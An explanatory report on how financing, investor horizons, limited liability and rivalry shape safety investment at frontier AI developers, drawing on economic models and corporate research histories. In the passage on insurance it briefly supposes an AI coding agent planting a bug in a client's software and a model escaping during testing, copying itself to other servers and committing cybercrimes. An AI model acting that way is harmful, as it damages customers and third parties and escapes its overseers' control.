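# How capital structure and investor horizons shape safety investment at frontier AI developers

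## How financing reaches a developer's safety budget

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Training and running these models takes enormous computing power, which developers pay for with money from shareholders, lenders, parent companies and customers. The same money has to cover their work to prevent the models from causing harm. Managers decide how much to spend on that work and how long to delay a product for safety, while answering to the people who finance and control the company.

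A company's capital structure is the mix of shares, debt and other claims that finances it, along with the rights attached to each. An investor's horizon is how long the investor expects to hold a stake. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that, without taxes or bankruptcy costs, a company is worth the same however it splits its finance between shares and debt. Jensen and Meckling (1976) pointed out that this result takes the company's future cash flows as given. It no longer holds if the people in charge make different decisions, including decisions about safety spending, because of who put up the money.

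### Shares, debt and control

A share entitles its holder to part of what is left once the company has paid everyone else. This cash-flow right covers profits, as well as the proceeds if someone buys the company. Most shares also carry control rights, which are votes to elect directors and decide major company matters. Cash-flow and control rights usually go together, but a company with dual-class shares can give a founder ten votes per share and outside investors one. A nonprofit or a trust can also elect directors while having little or no claim on the profits.

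A lender, by contrast, is due fixed repayments whatever the company earns, and normally has no vote as long as the payments arrive. Leverage is the share of a company's finance that is debt. If a company worth $50bn owes $30bn, its shares are worth the remaining $20bn. If the business then loses a fifth of its value, or $10bn, the shareholders lose half of theirs. If it loses more than $20bn, the shareholders have nothing left and the lenders begin to lose money. Shareholders never have to pay the company's debts themselves, a protection called limited liability.

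A developer's funders have more influence than their votes suggest. Gad Weiss of New York University argued on the European Corporate Governance Institute's blog, before OpenAI's restructuring, that investors and large technology companies can sway an AI start-up without formal control because it needs their capital, computing power and data. Giving the votes to someone committed to safety doesn't remove that dependence, and it may put decisions in the hands of people who know less about the product.

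Company law governs how directors may use their control. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's founding certificate. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company.

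The duty to balance leaves directors wide discretion. Any informed, disinterested decision satisfies it unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Directors owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they weigh. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2m if that is less. The company must give shareholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the statement unless its own rules require it.

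*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes a Delaware court's first ruling on these duties, issued on July 29, 2026. A private PBC that was short of capital took convertible debt from two existing investors. Converting the loans into shares would raise their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, but the court dismissed their claims. It held that PBC directors cannot simply pursue the best price for shareholders, and it protected the informed, disinterested committee that had approved the deal.

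A PBC board that delays a lucrative model for safety reasons can therefore expect strong protection in court, but so can a board that weighs the same interests and releases the model at once. Weiss doubts that directors needed the extra protection, since those of an ordinary company can already defend safety spending as good for long-term value. The PBC form does not make a board willing to spend on safety or provide the money to do so, and it did not stop a company in need of cash from ceding most of its ownership.

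### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a developer uses, and the revenue it gives up, to lower the risk of harm from its models. Developers fund research to make models behave as intended and to explain why they behave as they do. Before releasing a model, they test what it can do and how it might fail or be misused. They protect it from theft and sabotage, and monitor it for dangerous behaviour in use. A developer can also delay or cancel a release. This can cost more than all the other measures, but it does not appear in the budget because the cost is lost revenue.

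In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models developers that divide their chips among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, so that more computing for one use leaves less for the others. In Gan's scenario, developers racing at full speed put 5% of their computing into safety research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Raising every developer's safety share to 25% lowers the chance to 53.6%. Slowing all the developers down lowers it to 4.1%. These numbers are illustrative rather than forecasts, but the mechanism is general. If safety knowledge builds up over time and protects every later model, delay can reduce risk more than a larger research budget.

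Who benefits from safety spending matters as much as how much a developer spends. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt third parties. An AI coding agent that plants a bug in a client's core software hurts a customer, while a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits cybercrimes hurts third parties. Customers who can see a danger will pay less for the product, so the developer loses money even if nobody sues. Third parties can't apply this pressure because they bought nothing. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes from the economic literature that market pressure replaces much of the protection that liability law would give customers, but little of what it would give third parties. Market pressure also protects customers less when they cannot judge how safe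 a product is.

An AI developer may invest too little in safety even when its customers will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider serving several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. An agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, so it will pay for a safer model or do extra safety training itself. Competition pushes the agencies to invest more than would maximise their joint profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the rest. The provider may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fee and so captures only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, where the provider would capture even less of the value of its safety work.

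Many safety measures protect both customers and outsiders. Security that guards a customer's data also makes a dangerous model harder to steal. A developer's total safety spending is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects outsiders.

### Short horizons

Investors value a future dollar less than a dollar today. A dollar due in five years is worth 86 cents today at a discount rate of 3% a year, but only 62 cents at 10%. Safety measures cost money early and prevent accidents later, so a higher discount rate lowers the value of their benefits relative to their cost.

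A short holding period does not necessarily do harm. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader who plans to sell soon still gains from a long-term investment if the share price rises as soon as the company makes it. Short holding periods become a problem when the price does not reflect the investment's future pay-off, partly because trades unrelated to a company's prospects also move its share price.

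*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows that managers can neglect the future even when investors are perfectly rational. Investors predict future earnings from current earnings, but they cannot see every cost that managers cut to produce the current ones. To look more profitable, a manager who cares about today's share price therefore cuts spending that would pay off later. Investors know that managers do this and mark reported earnings down accordingly. A manager who stopped cutting would still face the markdown, so managers keep cutting, and good investments go unmade.

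The size of the effect depends on how much of their stake managers expect to sell at the current price (*s*), how much weight investors put on current earnings in predicting later ones (*a*), and the discount rate (*r*). In Stein's model, managers accept a hidden investment only if its annual return is at least *h*, where

1 + *h* = (1 + *r*) / (1 − *s*) × (1 + *s* × *a* / *r*).

If *r* is 10% and managers don't plan to sell any of their stake, the required return *h* is also 10%, as it should be. If they expect to sell 5% of their stake and investors put a weight of 0.2 on current earnings, *h* rises to 27%. If current earnings tell investors nothing about later ones, *h* is 16%.

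That last case resembles a young company that depends on products it has yet to build, where Stein expected less pressure than in a mature business. Pressure also eases when investors can see the investment, such as a new factory. Staff time and computing power used for safety are much harder to distinguish from ordinary running costs. A young developer may also lose its advantage if it must keep returning to investors for money, because the need to sell new shares raises *s*.

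Economists disagree about whether pressure from shareholders does damage. Jensen argued that it stops managers from wasting money on projects that only they want. Stein replied that outsiders who cannot see everything will cut good projects along with bad ones. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) note in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* that direct evidence is thin, and present a model in which private incentives fall faster than social ones as the wait for a pay-off lengthens.

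### Losses that stop at the company's assets

A company can lose no more than its assets, and Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this can lead it to take too little care. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100m may build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, and may then spend too little on running it safely. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, but a company that cares only about its own expected costs counts harm only up to the value of its assets. When the possible harm exceeds those assets, the company takes less care than is best for society, and if its assets are small enough it takes none.

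The liability rule affects how much care a company takes. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. A company can therefore avoid liability for negligence by taking proper care. Shavell found that this stronger incentive can induce proper care from companies whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause, though not from those with the fewest assets.

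Insurance does not solve the problem by itself. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards losses that the person with $30,000 would never have had to bear, so he has good reason not to buy it. A law can force him to, and care then improves if the insurer can observe it and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot observe care, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one with its own assets at stake.

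Trout assessed whether frontier developers have enough to lose by asking whether they could pay $20bn, and concluded that the large listed technology companies could and that, for major developers generally, other distortions matter more. The individual valuations in that analysis date from mid-2025, but the larger weakness is the $20bn threshold. Trout chose it because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. It doesn't estimate how much harm an AI system might do, and a company that can pay $20bn may be far from able to pay for $200bn of harm.

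### Gambling with lenders' money

Debt adds a conflict between a company's owners and its lenders. Jensen and Meckling compared the owner's position to playing poker with borrowed money when your own possible loss is small. They wrote that nobody would lend $100m to a business in which the owner had invested $10,000, because the owner would make unlikely bets with large payoffs, keeping most of the gain if they succeeded and leaving the lenders with most of the loss if they failed.

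Suppose the company that owes $30bn can either follow a careful plan that leaves it worth $50bn for certain, or rush out a product and end up worth $80bn or $10bn, with equal chances. The rush is the worse plan, since it leaves the company worth $45bn on average. But shareholders get an average of $25bn from the rush and $20bn from the careful plan, because they collect $50bn if the rush succeeds and lose only their shares if it fails. Their gain comes at the expense of the lenders, whose average falls from $30bn to $20bn, and economists call this risk shifting.

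Lenders who expect the owner to gamble pay less for the company's debt at the outset, so the owner bears the cost. They can also monitor what the company does. The owner's incentive to gamble is weak where lenders can do either, or where debt is a small part of the company's finance. However, lenders protect only themselves, so the public can still be exposed. A lender with first claim on a developer's data centres may be repaid in full after an accident, while victims are paid only after the lender.

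### One safety measure, several owners

Suppose a safety measure costs $1bn today and removes a 2% chance of an accident in year five that would cost society $200bn. The measure's value to the decision-maker is 2% of the loss they would bear, discounted over five years.

| Who decides | Discount rate | Loss they would bear | Value today | Worth $1bn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 3% | $200bn | $3.45bn | Yes |
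| Company worth $1 trillion, liable in full | 10% | $200bn | $2.48bn | Yes |
| Company worth $50bn, without debt | 10% | $50bn | $0.62bn | No |
| Shareholders of that company if lenders hold $30bn of its value | 10% | $20bn | $0.25bn | No |

The smaller company declines because $150bn of the harm falls on other people, not because it is impatient. Even if it discounted at 3%, as society does, the measure would be worth $0.86bn to it and it would still decline. At a 10% discount rate, any company with more than about $81bn of its own to lose would buy the measure. The trillion-dollar company would decline only if it discounted at more than 32% a year.

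In the debt case, the shareholders refuse to pay $1bn for a measure because much of the benefit would go to their lenders, not because they are gambling.

All this assumes that the company pays if the accident happens. If a court would make the trillion-dollar company pay only one time in four, the measure is worth $0.62bn to the company, which declines to buy it. The chance of having to pay must be at least 40% for the measure to be worth buying. The company may avoid paying because victims can't prove which model caused the harm, or because the government rescues it. Losing customers or having the product banned would give the company more reason to buy the measure, even without a lawsuit.

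A negligence rule could lead the smaller company to buy the measure after all. Suppose the measure cuts the chance of the accident from 5% to 3%, and courts treat it as proper care. Buying it then also frees the debt-free $50bn company from liability for the remaining 3% risk. That is worth $1.55bn, so the company buys it.

Suppose an investor in the trillion-dollar company will sell in year two. If the share price fully reflects the risk, the company will by then be worth about $3bn more with the measure than without it, or $2.48bn in today's money, so the investor wants the same thing as someone who never sells. If the price doesn't reflect the risk at all, the investor bears a share of the $1bn cost and gets nothing back. The price has to reflect at least 40% of the benefit for the measure to be worth its cost to this investor. That percentage is also multiplied by the chance that the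 company would be held liable. If that chance is 70% and the price reflects half of the benefit, the measure is worth $0.87bn to this investor, which is less than it costs, and a company run for such investors would reject it.

### Shortage of money

A financing constraint is a shortage of cash or credit that makes a company forgo spending it would otherwise find worthwhile, including spending on safety. Selling new shares is expensive because buyers suspect that managers sell when the price is too high. Stein added that the damage begins before the sale, because managers who know they will need new shareholders immediately start trying to make current results look better. A company with ample reserves can tolerate looking unprofitable for a while.

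A shortage of money cuts safety spending if safety is the easiest thing to postpone. It can also reduce risk, because a developer that cannot pay for its next large training run advances more slowly, and slower progress is safer under the assumptions of Gan's baseline. More funding therefore improves safety only if enough of it goes to safety work to offset the faster progress it also pays for. Compute commitments can tighten the financial constraint because they oblige a developer to pay for computing power for years ahead, whatever it earns.

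### Rivals

Competition can outweigh the influence of any one company's investors. In Gan's baseline, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule on research. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.083. Each developer is impatient and counts only its own third of the shared danger, but those two factors alone would lead it to refuse the extra month only if the month lowered the hazard by 0.0075 or less. The prize for arriving first has to explain why developers refuse the much larger reduction.

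Gan assumes a discount rate of about 3% a year. Using 10% instead raises the 0.0075 to about 0.024, which is still far below 0.083. On these numbers, replacing impatient investors with patient ones would barely slow the race. But this result depends on how Gan sets the strength of the contest, which is whatever level makes developers choose the racing speed that the scenario starts from. The contest is therefore credited with everything that the other forces leave unexplained. Its share of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule also varies with the risk at full speed. Averaged over the orders in which one can remove the forces, that share is 65% when full speed carries a 75% risk and 44% when it carries a 25% risk.

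Patience matters more in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Its two firms can change speed at any time and observe each other's changes, whereas Gan's developers fix their research shares once. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and the danger grows as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of safety research. Both firms race when the danger is low, and the leader holds back out of self-interest when it is high. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. A lower discount rate widens the range of conditions in which restraint holds, because a patient firm places more value on the future profit it could lose.

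Restraint of this kind requires each firm to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that it becomes harder to sustain when a developer can build up capability in private before releasing it, because the developer can gain a large lead before its rival reacts. In Gan's model, when only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds them all. Patient owners at one company may therefore bear the full cost of a delay that improves safety only a little.

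## Bell Labs, DuPont and newly listed companies: research under shareholder pressure

Companies have funded scientific research for more than a century, far longer than they have had AI safety teams. Like safety work, research costs money now and pays off years later, if at all, and much of its benefit goes to rivals and the public. If short horizons make companies neglect the future, research should be among the first things they cut.

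### Bell Labs

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, founded Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925 with its equipment-making subsidiary, Western Electric. AT&T's local telephone companies paid AT&T a small share of their revenue for research and other services, and Western Electric paid to develop the equipment it sold them. Regulators let telephone charges cover approved costs plus a return on capital. Research counted as a cost, so customers paid for it in their telephone bills, and most could not switch to another telephone company.

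This income allowed Bell Labs to keep scientists on problems that might take decades. They built the first transistor in 1947 and the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of information there in 1948, and in 1964 two radio astronomers using one of its antennas picked up radiation left over from the Big Bang. AT&T ran the telephone network and made the equipment, so it could expect to profit from anything that improved telephones. It earned much less from other discoveries. Under a 1956 settlement with the US government, it had to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, free of charge to almost any American company, and stay out of most other industries.

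The same arrangement paid for reliability, which is the closest Bell Labs came to safety investment. AT&T owned the exchanges and the telephones in people's homes, so it bore much of the cost when they broke, and it could recover what it spent on prevention. For its first large electronic exchange, which opened in the 1960s, engineers aimed for no more than two hours out of service in 40 years.

AT&T did all this as a publicly traded company. It had around three million shareholders, more than any other company, and many were small investors who wanted a steady dividend. Cutting research would have done little for them, because regulators could have lowered customers' charges to match the savings. Bell Labs is therefore better evidence for the value of a protected income than for that of patient shareholders.

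AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle another government lawsuit, and lost the fees they had paid for research. It kept most of Bell Labs, while the local companies set up their own joint laboratory. Basic research at Bell Labs continued for a time, including Steven Chu's 1985 work on cooling atoms with lasers, which later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. But AT&T now had to compete for long-distance calls and equipment orders, and its managers tied research more closely to products.

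In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies, a separate listed company that took most of Bell Labs with it. Lucent depended on orders from telephone companies, and investors expected it to grow fast. The US securities regulator later charged it with improperly booking more than $1bn of revenue in its 2000 financial year. Lucent's revenue fell from about $38bn in 1999 to $8.5bn in 2003, partly because orders collapsed and partly because it had spun off divisions. It cut research along with much else. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and two years later the merged company withdrew from basic research in physics.

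By then Bell Labs had lost its captive customers, gained competitors, come under pressure from the stock market and run short of money. The history isn't enough to separate these causes, but AT&T was listed throughout the laboratory's best years, which suggests that the source of the money mattered more than the listing.

### DuPont

The chemical company DuPont paid for research out of profits it made in competitive markets. Its central research organisation dated from the 1920s and worked apart from the divisions that sold products. DuPont scientists invented nylon and Kevlar, and another, Charles Pedersen, shared a Nobel Prize in 1987.

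In 2014 Trian Partners, an activist hedge fund led by Nelson Peltz, began a campaign against DuPont's management. Activist funds buy stakes in listed companies and press for changes they expect to raise the share price. Trian argued that DuPont's large research budget brought in too little money. A critic of the campaign wrote in The New York Times (2015) that Peltz had openly declared that he aimed to close the central laboratories and split the company into three. Trian sought four board seats, but DuPont's shareholders voted down its candidates in May 2015. The chief executive still left that October, and her successor, Edward Breen, announced a merger with the rival chemical company Dow in December.

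The cuts followed within weeks. The Chemical Engineer's *DuPont cuts 1,700 jobs ahead of Dow merger* reported that DuPont would shed about a tenth of its 63,000 employees and had merged its central research unit with the rest of its research and development (R&D). A DuPont scientist quoted anonymously in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DuPont Central R&D cuts* wrote that about 200 of the unit's 250 scientists would have to find other work, though some might move to DuPont's business divisions. The unit had employed 400 people in 2013, before DuPont transferred some and laid off others. DuPont's chief technology officer, quoted in AndNowUKnow's *DuPont to Cut 200 More Jobs*, described the change as a redesign that would let central research "assess and seed" new science-based businesses.

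DuPont had recently earned $3.5bn in a year on sales of $35bn, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the decision. Trian had also singled out the laboratories before DuPont cut them, which is stronger evidence of a link to the campaign than timing alone. But DuPont might have made the cuts anyway. European Rubber Journal's *DuPont plans to cut more than 5,000 jobs* reports three earlier rounds of job losses between 2008 and 2012, totalling 6,000, all before Trian's campaign. Farm markets were also weak, and the merger gave the two companies an obvious reason to combine their laboratories.

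Trian lost the vote, but DuPont later made much the same changes Trian had demanded. Directors who keep their seats can still give way if they fear another campaign or come to agree with the critics. Finding out how much of this would have happened without the activists requires comparing many companies.

### The wider retreat from science

*The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) followed 4,608 listed American companies from 1980 to 2006, all of which spent money on R&D and held at least one patent. The economists found 452,297 articles that these companies' employees wrote or co-wrote in the Web of Science, a database of scientific journals. They used articles to measure research and patents to measure development, the work of turning knowledge into products.

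Among companies that published at all, the average number of articles a year fell by about 60%, while the number of patents roughly doubled. Part of the fall came from new companies that did little science, but companies that had already published in the early 1980s also cut back, from about 19 articles a year to 14 over a decade. The number of articles in the most influential journals fell by about a third, while the number in the least influential journals hardly declined. IBM published 1,212 articles in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

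Arora and colleagues then estimated how much investors valued the research. They related each company's market value to its physical assets, R&D spending, patents and past articles, giving older work less weight. For companies with established research programmes, an extra article was associated with about $900,000 of additional market value in the 1980s, but $295,000 by the end of the 1990s. The value investors placed on patents did not fall.

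Arora and colleagues concluded that companies did less research because they were getting less benefit from doing it themselves. Higher research costs could also have led companies to cut back, but would have made their existing knowledge more valuable because it would cost more to replace. The value of that knowledge fell, which is evidence against higher costs as the explanation. Science itself was no less useful, since patents cited scientific articles more often than before and the articles they cited were no older.

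Shareholder pressure is one possible reason for the change. Arora and colleagues note that annual trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose from 12% of shares in 1960 to 73% in 1987. By 2010 the figure for US exchanges was 300%, which means investors held a share for four months on average. But they also give reasons that don't depend on investors' patience. Companies had narrowed their range of businesses, so they were less likely to have a use for an unexpected discovery. For example, Xerox, a photocopier company, invented the windows-and-icons computer screen, but Apple and Microsoft profited from it. Foreign competition may have squeezed the profits that paid for research. Universities and start-ups had also become better at selling inventions, so large companies could buy what they once had to discover.

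*Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the 2018 paper, linked the decline to globalisation and companies' narrower scope. The later version discusses these causes without testing them against one another. It also reports that between 1997 and 2007, after adjusting for changes in sales, unlisted European companies reduced their scientific publishing at about the same rate as listed ones. This weakens the shareholder-pressure explanation, because the unlisted companies had no share price to defend but faced the same competition and could buy the same inventions.

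Investors may have come to value research less because it had become less profitable, or because they had become worse at looking ahead. Arora and colleagues checked their result against 26,884 takeovers, where managers rather than stock market traders set the price. Buyers paid more for companies that had published more research in the earlier deals, but almost nothing extra in the later ones. This is consistent with research having become less profitable to own, though managers worried about their own share price could make the same choice.

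### After a hedge fund arrives

Ferracuti, Standridge and Vashishtha's *How Hedge Fund Activism Contributes to the Retreat from Corporate Science* (2026) tests the effect of shareholder pressure more directly, by comparing companies that activist hedge funds targeted with similar companies that they left alone. The sample covers 639 campaigns over two decades, aimed at 487 companies that did research, according to *How Hedge Fund Activism Leads Companies Away From Basic Research* from the Fuqua School of Business. The funds typically held their stakes for around two years.

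The comparison subtracts the change at similar companies from the change at targeted ones. Suppose targeted companies went from 100 articles a year to 75 after a campaign, while similar companies went from 100 to 92 over the same years. The method attributes 17 of the 25 lost articles to the campaign and the other 8 to whatever affected both groups. In the actual data, Ferracuti and colleagues found that campaigns reduced the number of scientific articles by 14–20% over the next five years. (The Fuqua account gives 20–30%.) The fall was steepest in high-impact journals, so the companies were not just cutting weak research.

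Companies might have kept doing the same science but stopped publishing it. To check, Ferracuti and colleagues studied drug companies, whose research can be tracked even when it isn't published in journals. They scored each potential drug by how closely its chemical structure resembled those of existing drugs. After a campaign, companies pursued 31% fewer original compounds and 133% more "me-too" drugs, which closely resemble known drugs. The total amount of drug development did not change, but it shifted toward less risky projects.

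The main doubt is about how hedge funds choose their targets. A fund may pick a company whose research is already failing, or whose managers are about to cut it, and matching companies on past results can't remove differences that only managers and directors know about. Many earlier studies found that activists improve a company's performance. In *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, Baker (2021) compared targets with companies that resembled them more closely and found no improvement, but investment still fell and payments to shareholders still rose.

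Other results are more favorable to the activists. Brav, Jiang and colleagues, in *How does hedge fund activism reshape corporate innovation?*, found that targeted companies spent less on R&D over the following five years but produced more patents, which other inventors cited more often. This is compatible with the fall in scientific articles, because a company that drops open-ended research and concentrates on what it does best may well get more useful patents for less money. Shareholders gain if the abandoned research would never have paid them back, but other companies and the public lose any benefit they would have had from it.

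*Disentangling the effects of hedge fund activism*, a 2020 study, found that activist campaigns lowered spending on R&D and equipment, reduced employment and depressed "corporate social performance", a broad measure of how companies treat workers, the environment and the public. This measure is more closely related to safety than patent counts are, although a company can score badly on it without being dangerous. The finding suggests that activists' savings come partly from spending that benefits outsiders.

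### What a stock market listing does to inventors

A hedge fund can only put this sort of pressure on a company whose shares it can buy. Private companies become exposed to it when they first sell shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). In 2010, two years before Facebook listed, Mark Zuckerberg said that being private was better because the company wanted to take big risks on new products.

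It is hard to tell whether he was right, because companies choose when to list. Many list just after a breakthrough, when their shares will sell for a good price. Their next inventions will probably be less impressive whether they list or not, so comparing the years before and after an IPO will make listing appear to cause a decline that would have happened anyway.

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) starts with companies that had applied to list, some of which completed the IPO while others withdrew and stayed private. The two groups were at a similar stage of development. An earlier draft, covering 1,488 completed listings and 323 withdrawn ones between 1985 and 2003, found no significant difference in their previous patents, size or research spending. But a company might have withdrawn because its managers or investors had learned something about its prospects that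 isn't in the data.

The second step relies on chance movements in the stock market. After filing to list, a company spends weeks or months finding buyers for its shares, and it is more likely to give up if the market drops in the meantime. Bernstein used changes in the Nasdaq, an American stock index with many technology companies, over the two months after each filing. The index rose by an average of 3% for companies that went on to list and fell by 6% for those that withdrew. Companies that filed in the same year got good or bad markets largely by chance, much as patients in a trial get a drug or a placebo.

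An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose there are equal numbers of strong, middling and weak companies, whose later patents would score 130, 100 and 70 for quality if they stayed private. Listing lowers any company's score by 40 points. Strong companies always list and weak ones always withdraw, while middling companies list only if the Nasdaq rises.

| Company | Nasdaq rises | Nasdaq falls |
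|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lists, scores 90 | Lists, scores 90 |
| Middling | Lists, scores 60 | Withdraws, scores 100 |
| Weak | Withdraws, scores 70 | Withdraws, scores 70 |
| Average score | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| Share that list | Two-thirds | One-third |

If the market is equally likely to rise or fall, companies that list and companies that withdraw both average 80 points, so a simple comparison would show no effect from listing. This comparison misses the damage because the better companies are the ones that list. Comparing the two columns gives the right answer. A rising market lowers the average score by 13.3 points and leads an extra third of the companies to list. Dividing 13.3 by one-third gives the 40-point loss caused by listing.

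This works only if the two-month market movement affects later inventions solely through the decision to list. A falling Nasdaq might, for instance, mean that a whole technology is no longer promising. Bernstein therefore divided the number of times later patents cited each patent by the average for patents in the same technology and year, so that a slump in the field would lower both numbers. As a further check, Bernstein looked at market movements after companies had decided whether to list, and found that they had no effect on later inventions.

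"Does Going Public Affect Innovation?" (Bernstein, 2015) reports that listing lowered the average quality of a company's patents by about 40% over the five years after filing but did not change their number. Inventors at newly listed companies were about 18% more likely to leave than inventors at companies that stayed private, and the patents of those who remained fell in quality by 48%. Listed companies partly made up for this by buying other businesses. Purchased patents came to almost a third of their total over the five years and were better than the ones they produced themselves.

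Bernstein considered several reasons for the decline. A listed company might neglect new inventions because it has the money to turn existing ones into products. But the decline also appeared among the largest companies, in software, where bringing a product to market costs less, and among companies that had listed in order to pay for innovation. Pressure on managers fits the evidence better, since the decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore better protected from impatient shareholders. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because companies don't choose at random which chief executives chair the board. Inventors may also work less hard, or leave, because the listing has made them rich and reduced their share of whatever they invent next.

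Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2020), in *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation*, applied the same method to employment records for all kinds of staff. Listing raised the rate at which employees left for important jobs at start-ups by more than five percentage points. Total employment grew by over 22% a year for three years, so the companies did not lack money for staff. Babina and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on patents, because a company may change what it patents once it lists. They call the patent evidence on listings mixed, and cite work by Acharya and Xu that found listing improved innovation.

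The 40% figure measures the effect on companies like the middling ones in the example, whose decision to list depended on the market. A company that would list in almost any conditions might react differently. The study also covers only what happens after a listing, as Bernstein points out in *IPOs and Innovation*. The prospect of an IPO may be the reason investors fund a start-up at all, and inventors who leave may do good work elsewhere.

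### Listed and private companies compared

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared investment in buildings and equipment at private and listed American companies of similar size in the same industry. It used accounts from 99,040 private companies and 4,360 listed ones between 2001 and 2011. Private companies invested more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to improved opportunities. In a separate sample, some companies had listed without raising new money, which changed their ownership but nothing else about their finances. These companies also invested more, and responded more strongly to opportunities, before listing than after.

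The economists then tested whether short-termism was the cause. If managers trim investments that investors can't see, as in Stein's model, they should be more tempted to do so when investors put more weight on current earnings. Where share prices barely moved on earnings news, listed and private companies responded to opportunities equally well. Where prices moved more, listed companies responded less, while private companies' response did not change. A general preference among managers for a quiet life would not produce this pattern.

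The largest tenth of listed companies were an exception, responding to new opportunities much more strongly than the rest. Alphabet, Microsoft and the other large companies that pay for much of frontier AI are in that tenth, so the main finding may not apply to them.

Newer evidence contradicts part of this account. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used tax returns representing all American corporations, rather than data on the clients of particular accounting firms. It found that listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical capital, but listed companies spent roughly 50% more on R&D relative to their assets. Earnings pressure narrowed this gap but did not close it. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2018), also tracked companies that changed status and found that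 they devoted a larger share of their investment to R&D after listing and a smaller share after going private again.

Tax records cover more companies and count R&D directly, so they are the better guide to how much listed companies spend, but they don't show what the spending produces. Gao, Hsu and Li (2018), in *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, compared patents from 1997 to 2008 and found that listed companies stayed closer to existing knowledge, while private companies explored more new areas. After examining several explanations, they concluded that shorter investor horizons were a key reason. Together with Bernstein's results, this suggests that a listing can increase a company's research budget while making its research less adventurous.

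### From research to safety

If AI developers react to investors as the drug companies did, they could keep total safety spending steady while moving money from work that resembles basic research to work that resembles product development. Learning to read a model's goals from its internal workings resembles basic research because it may take years, might fail, and would help every rival once published. A filter that stops a chatbot from embarrassing a paying customer next month is closer to product development. People who aren't customers would be less protected after such a shift, even though customers would keep their protection.

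The comparison with AI developers is an analogy, and articles and patents are poor measures of safety. A developer may do as much safety research as before but stop publishing it to keep an advantage over rivals, or because the results would help someone misuse a model. It may also publish a great deal and still release a dangerous model too soon. Ferracuti and colleagues could check their count of articles against the drugs that companies pursued. The same check at an AI developer would require records of what its safety teams worked on and whether managers acted on the results.

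The direction of the effect is also uncertain. The public loses discoveries and gains little when a chemical company gives up exploratory research, but it may gain time for safety work when an AI developer gives up exploratory research into more capable models, even if some discoveries are lost. Investor pressure could therefore reduce one danger by slowing capabilities research while also cutting funding for safety research meant to address another. However, the newly listed companies in Bernstein's study did not slow down overall, since they used their money to buy inventions from outside in place of those they no longer produced themselves.

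A developer can buy some kinds of safety work from outside, by paying experts to test a model or taking over a start-up that makes monitoring software. But no supplier can delay a release for it. It may also struggle to replace safety researchers who know its models well and are willing to object to a release.

The finding on staff losses applies most easily to AI developers, since it depends on employees being able to sell their shares and not on what they research. The comparison is still loose, because the IPO was the first good chance to sell for many employees of the start-ups Bernstein studied, while the largest private AI developers have already let employees sell shares from time to time. A listing such as Anthropic's may therefore lead to fewer departures. Injury rates at companies under pressure to meet earnings targets measure safety more directly than any of these findings, because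 they count harm to people.

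## Drug trials: how long waits and tight money change what companies develop

Cancer research shows how long a company expected to wait for a return, which can't be seen from the articles and patents its research produced. Before selling a drug in the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. For a cancer drug, this usually means showing that patients live longer, so researchers have to follow patients until enough of them have died to reveal a difference between treatments. Trials therefore take longer for cancers that patients survive for longer.

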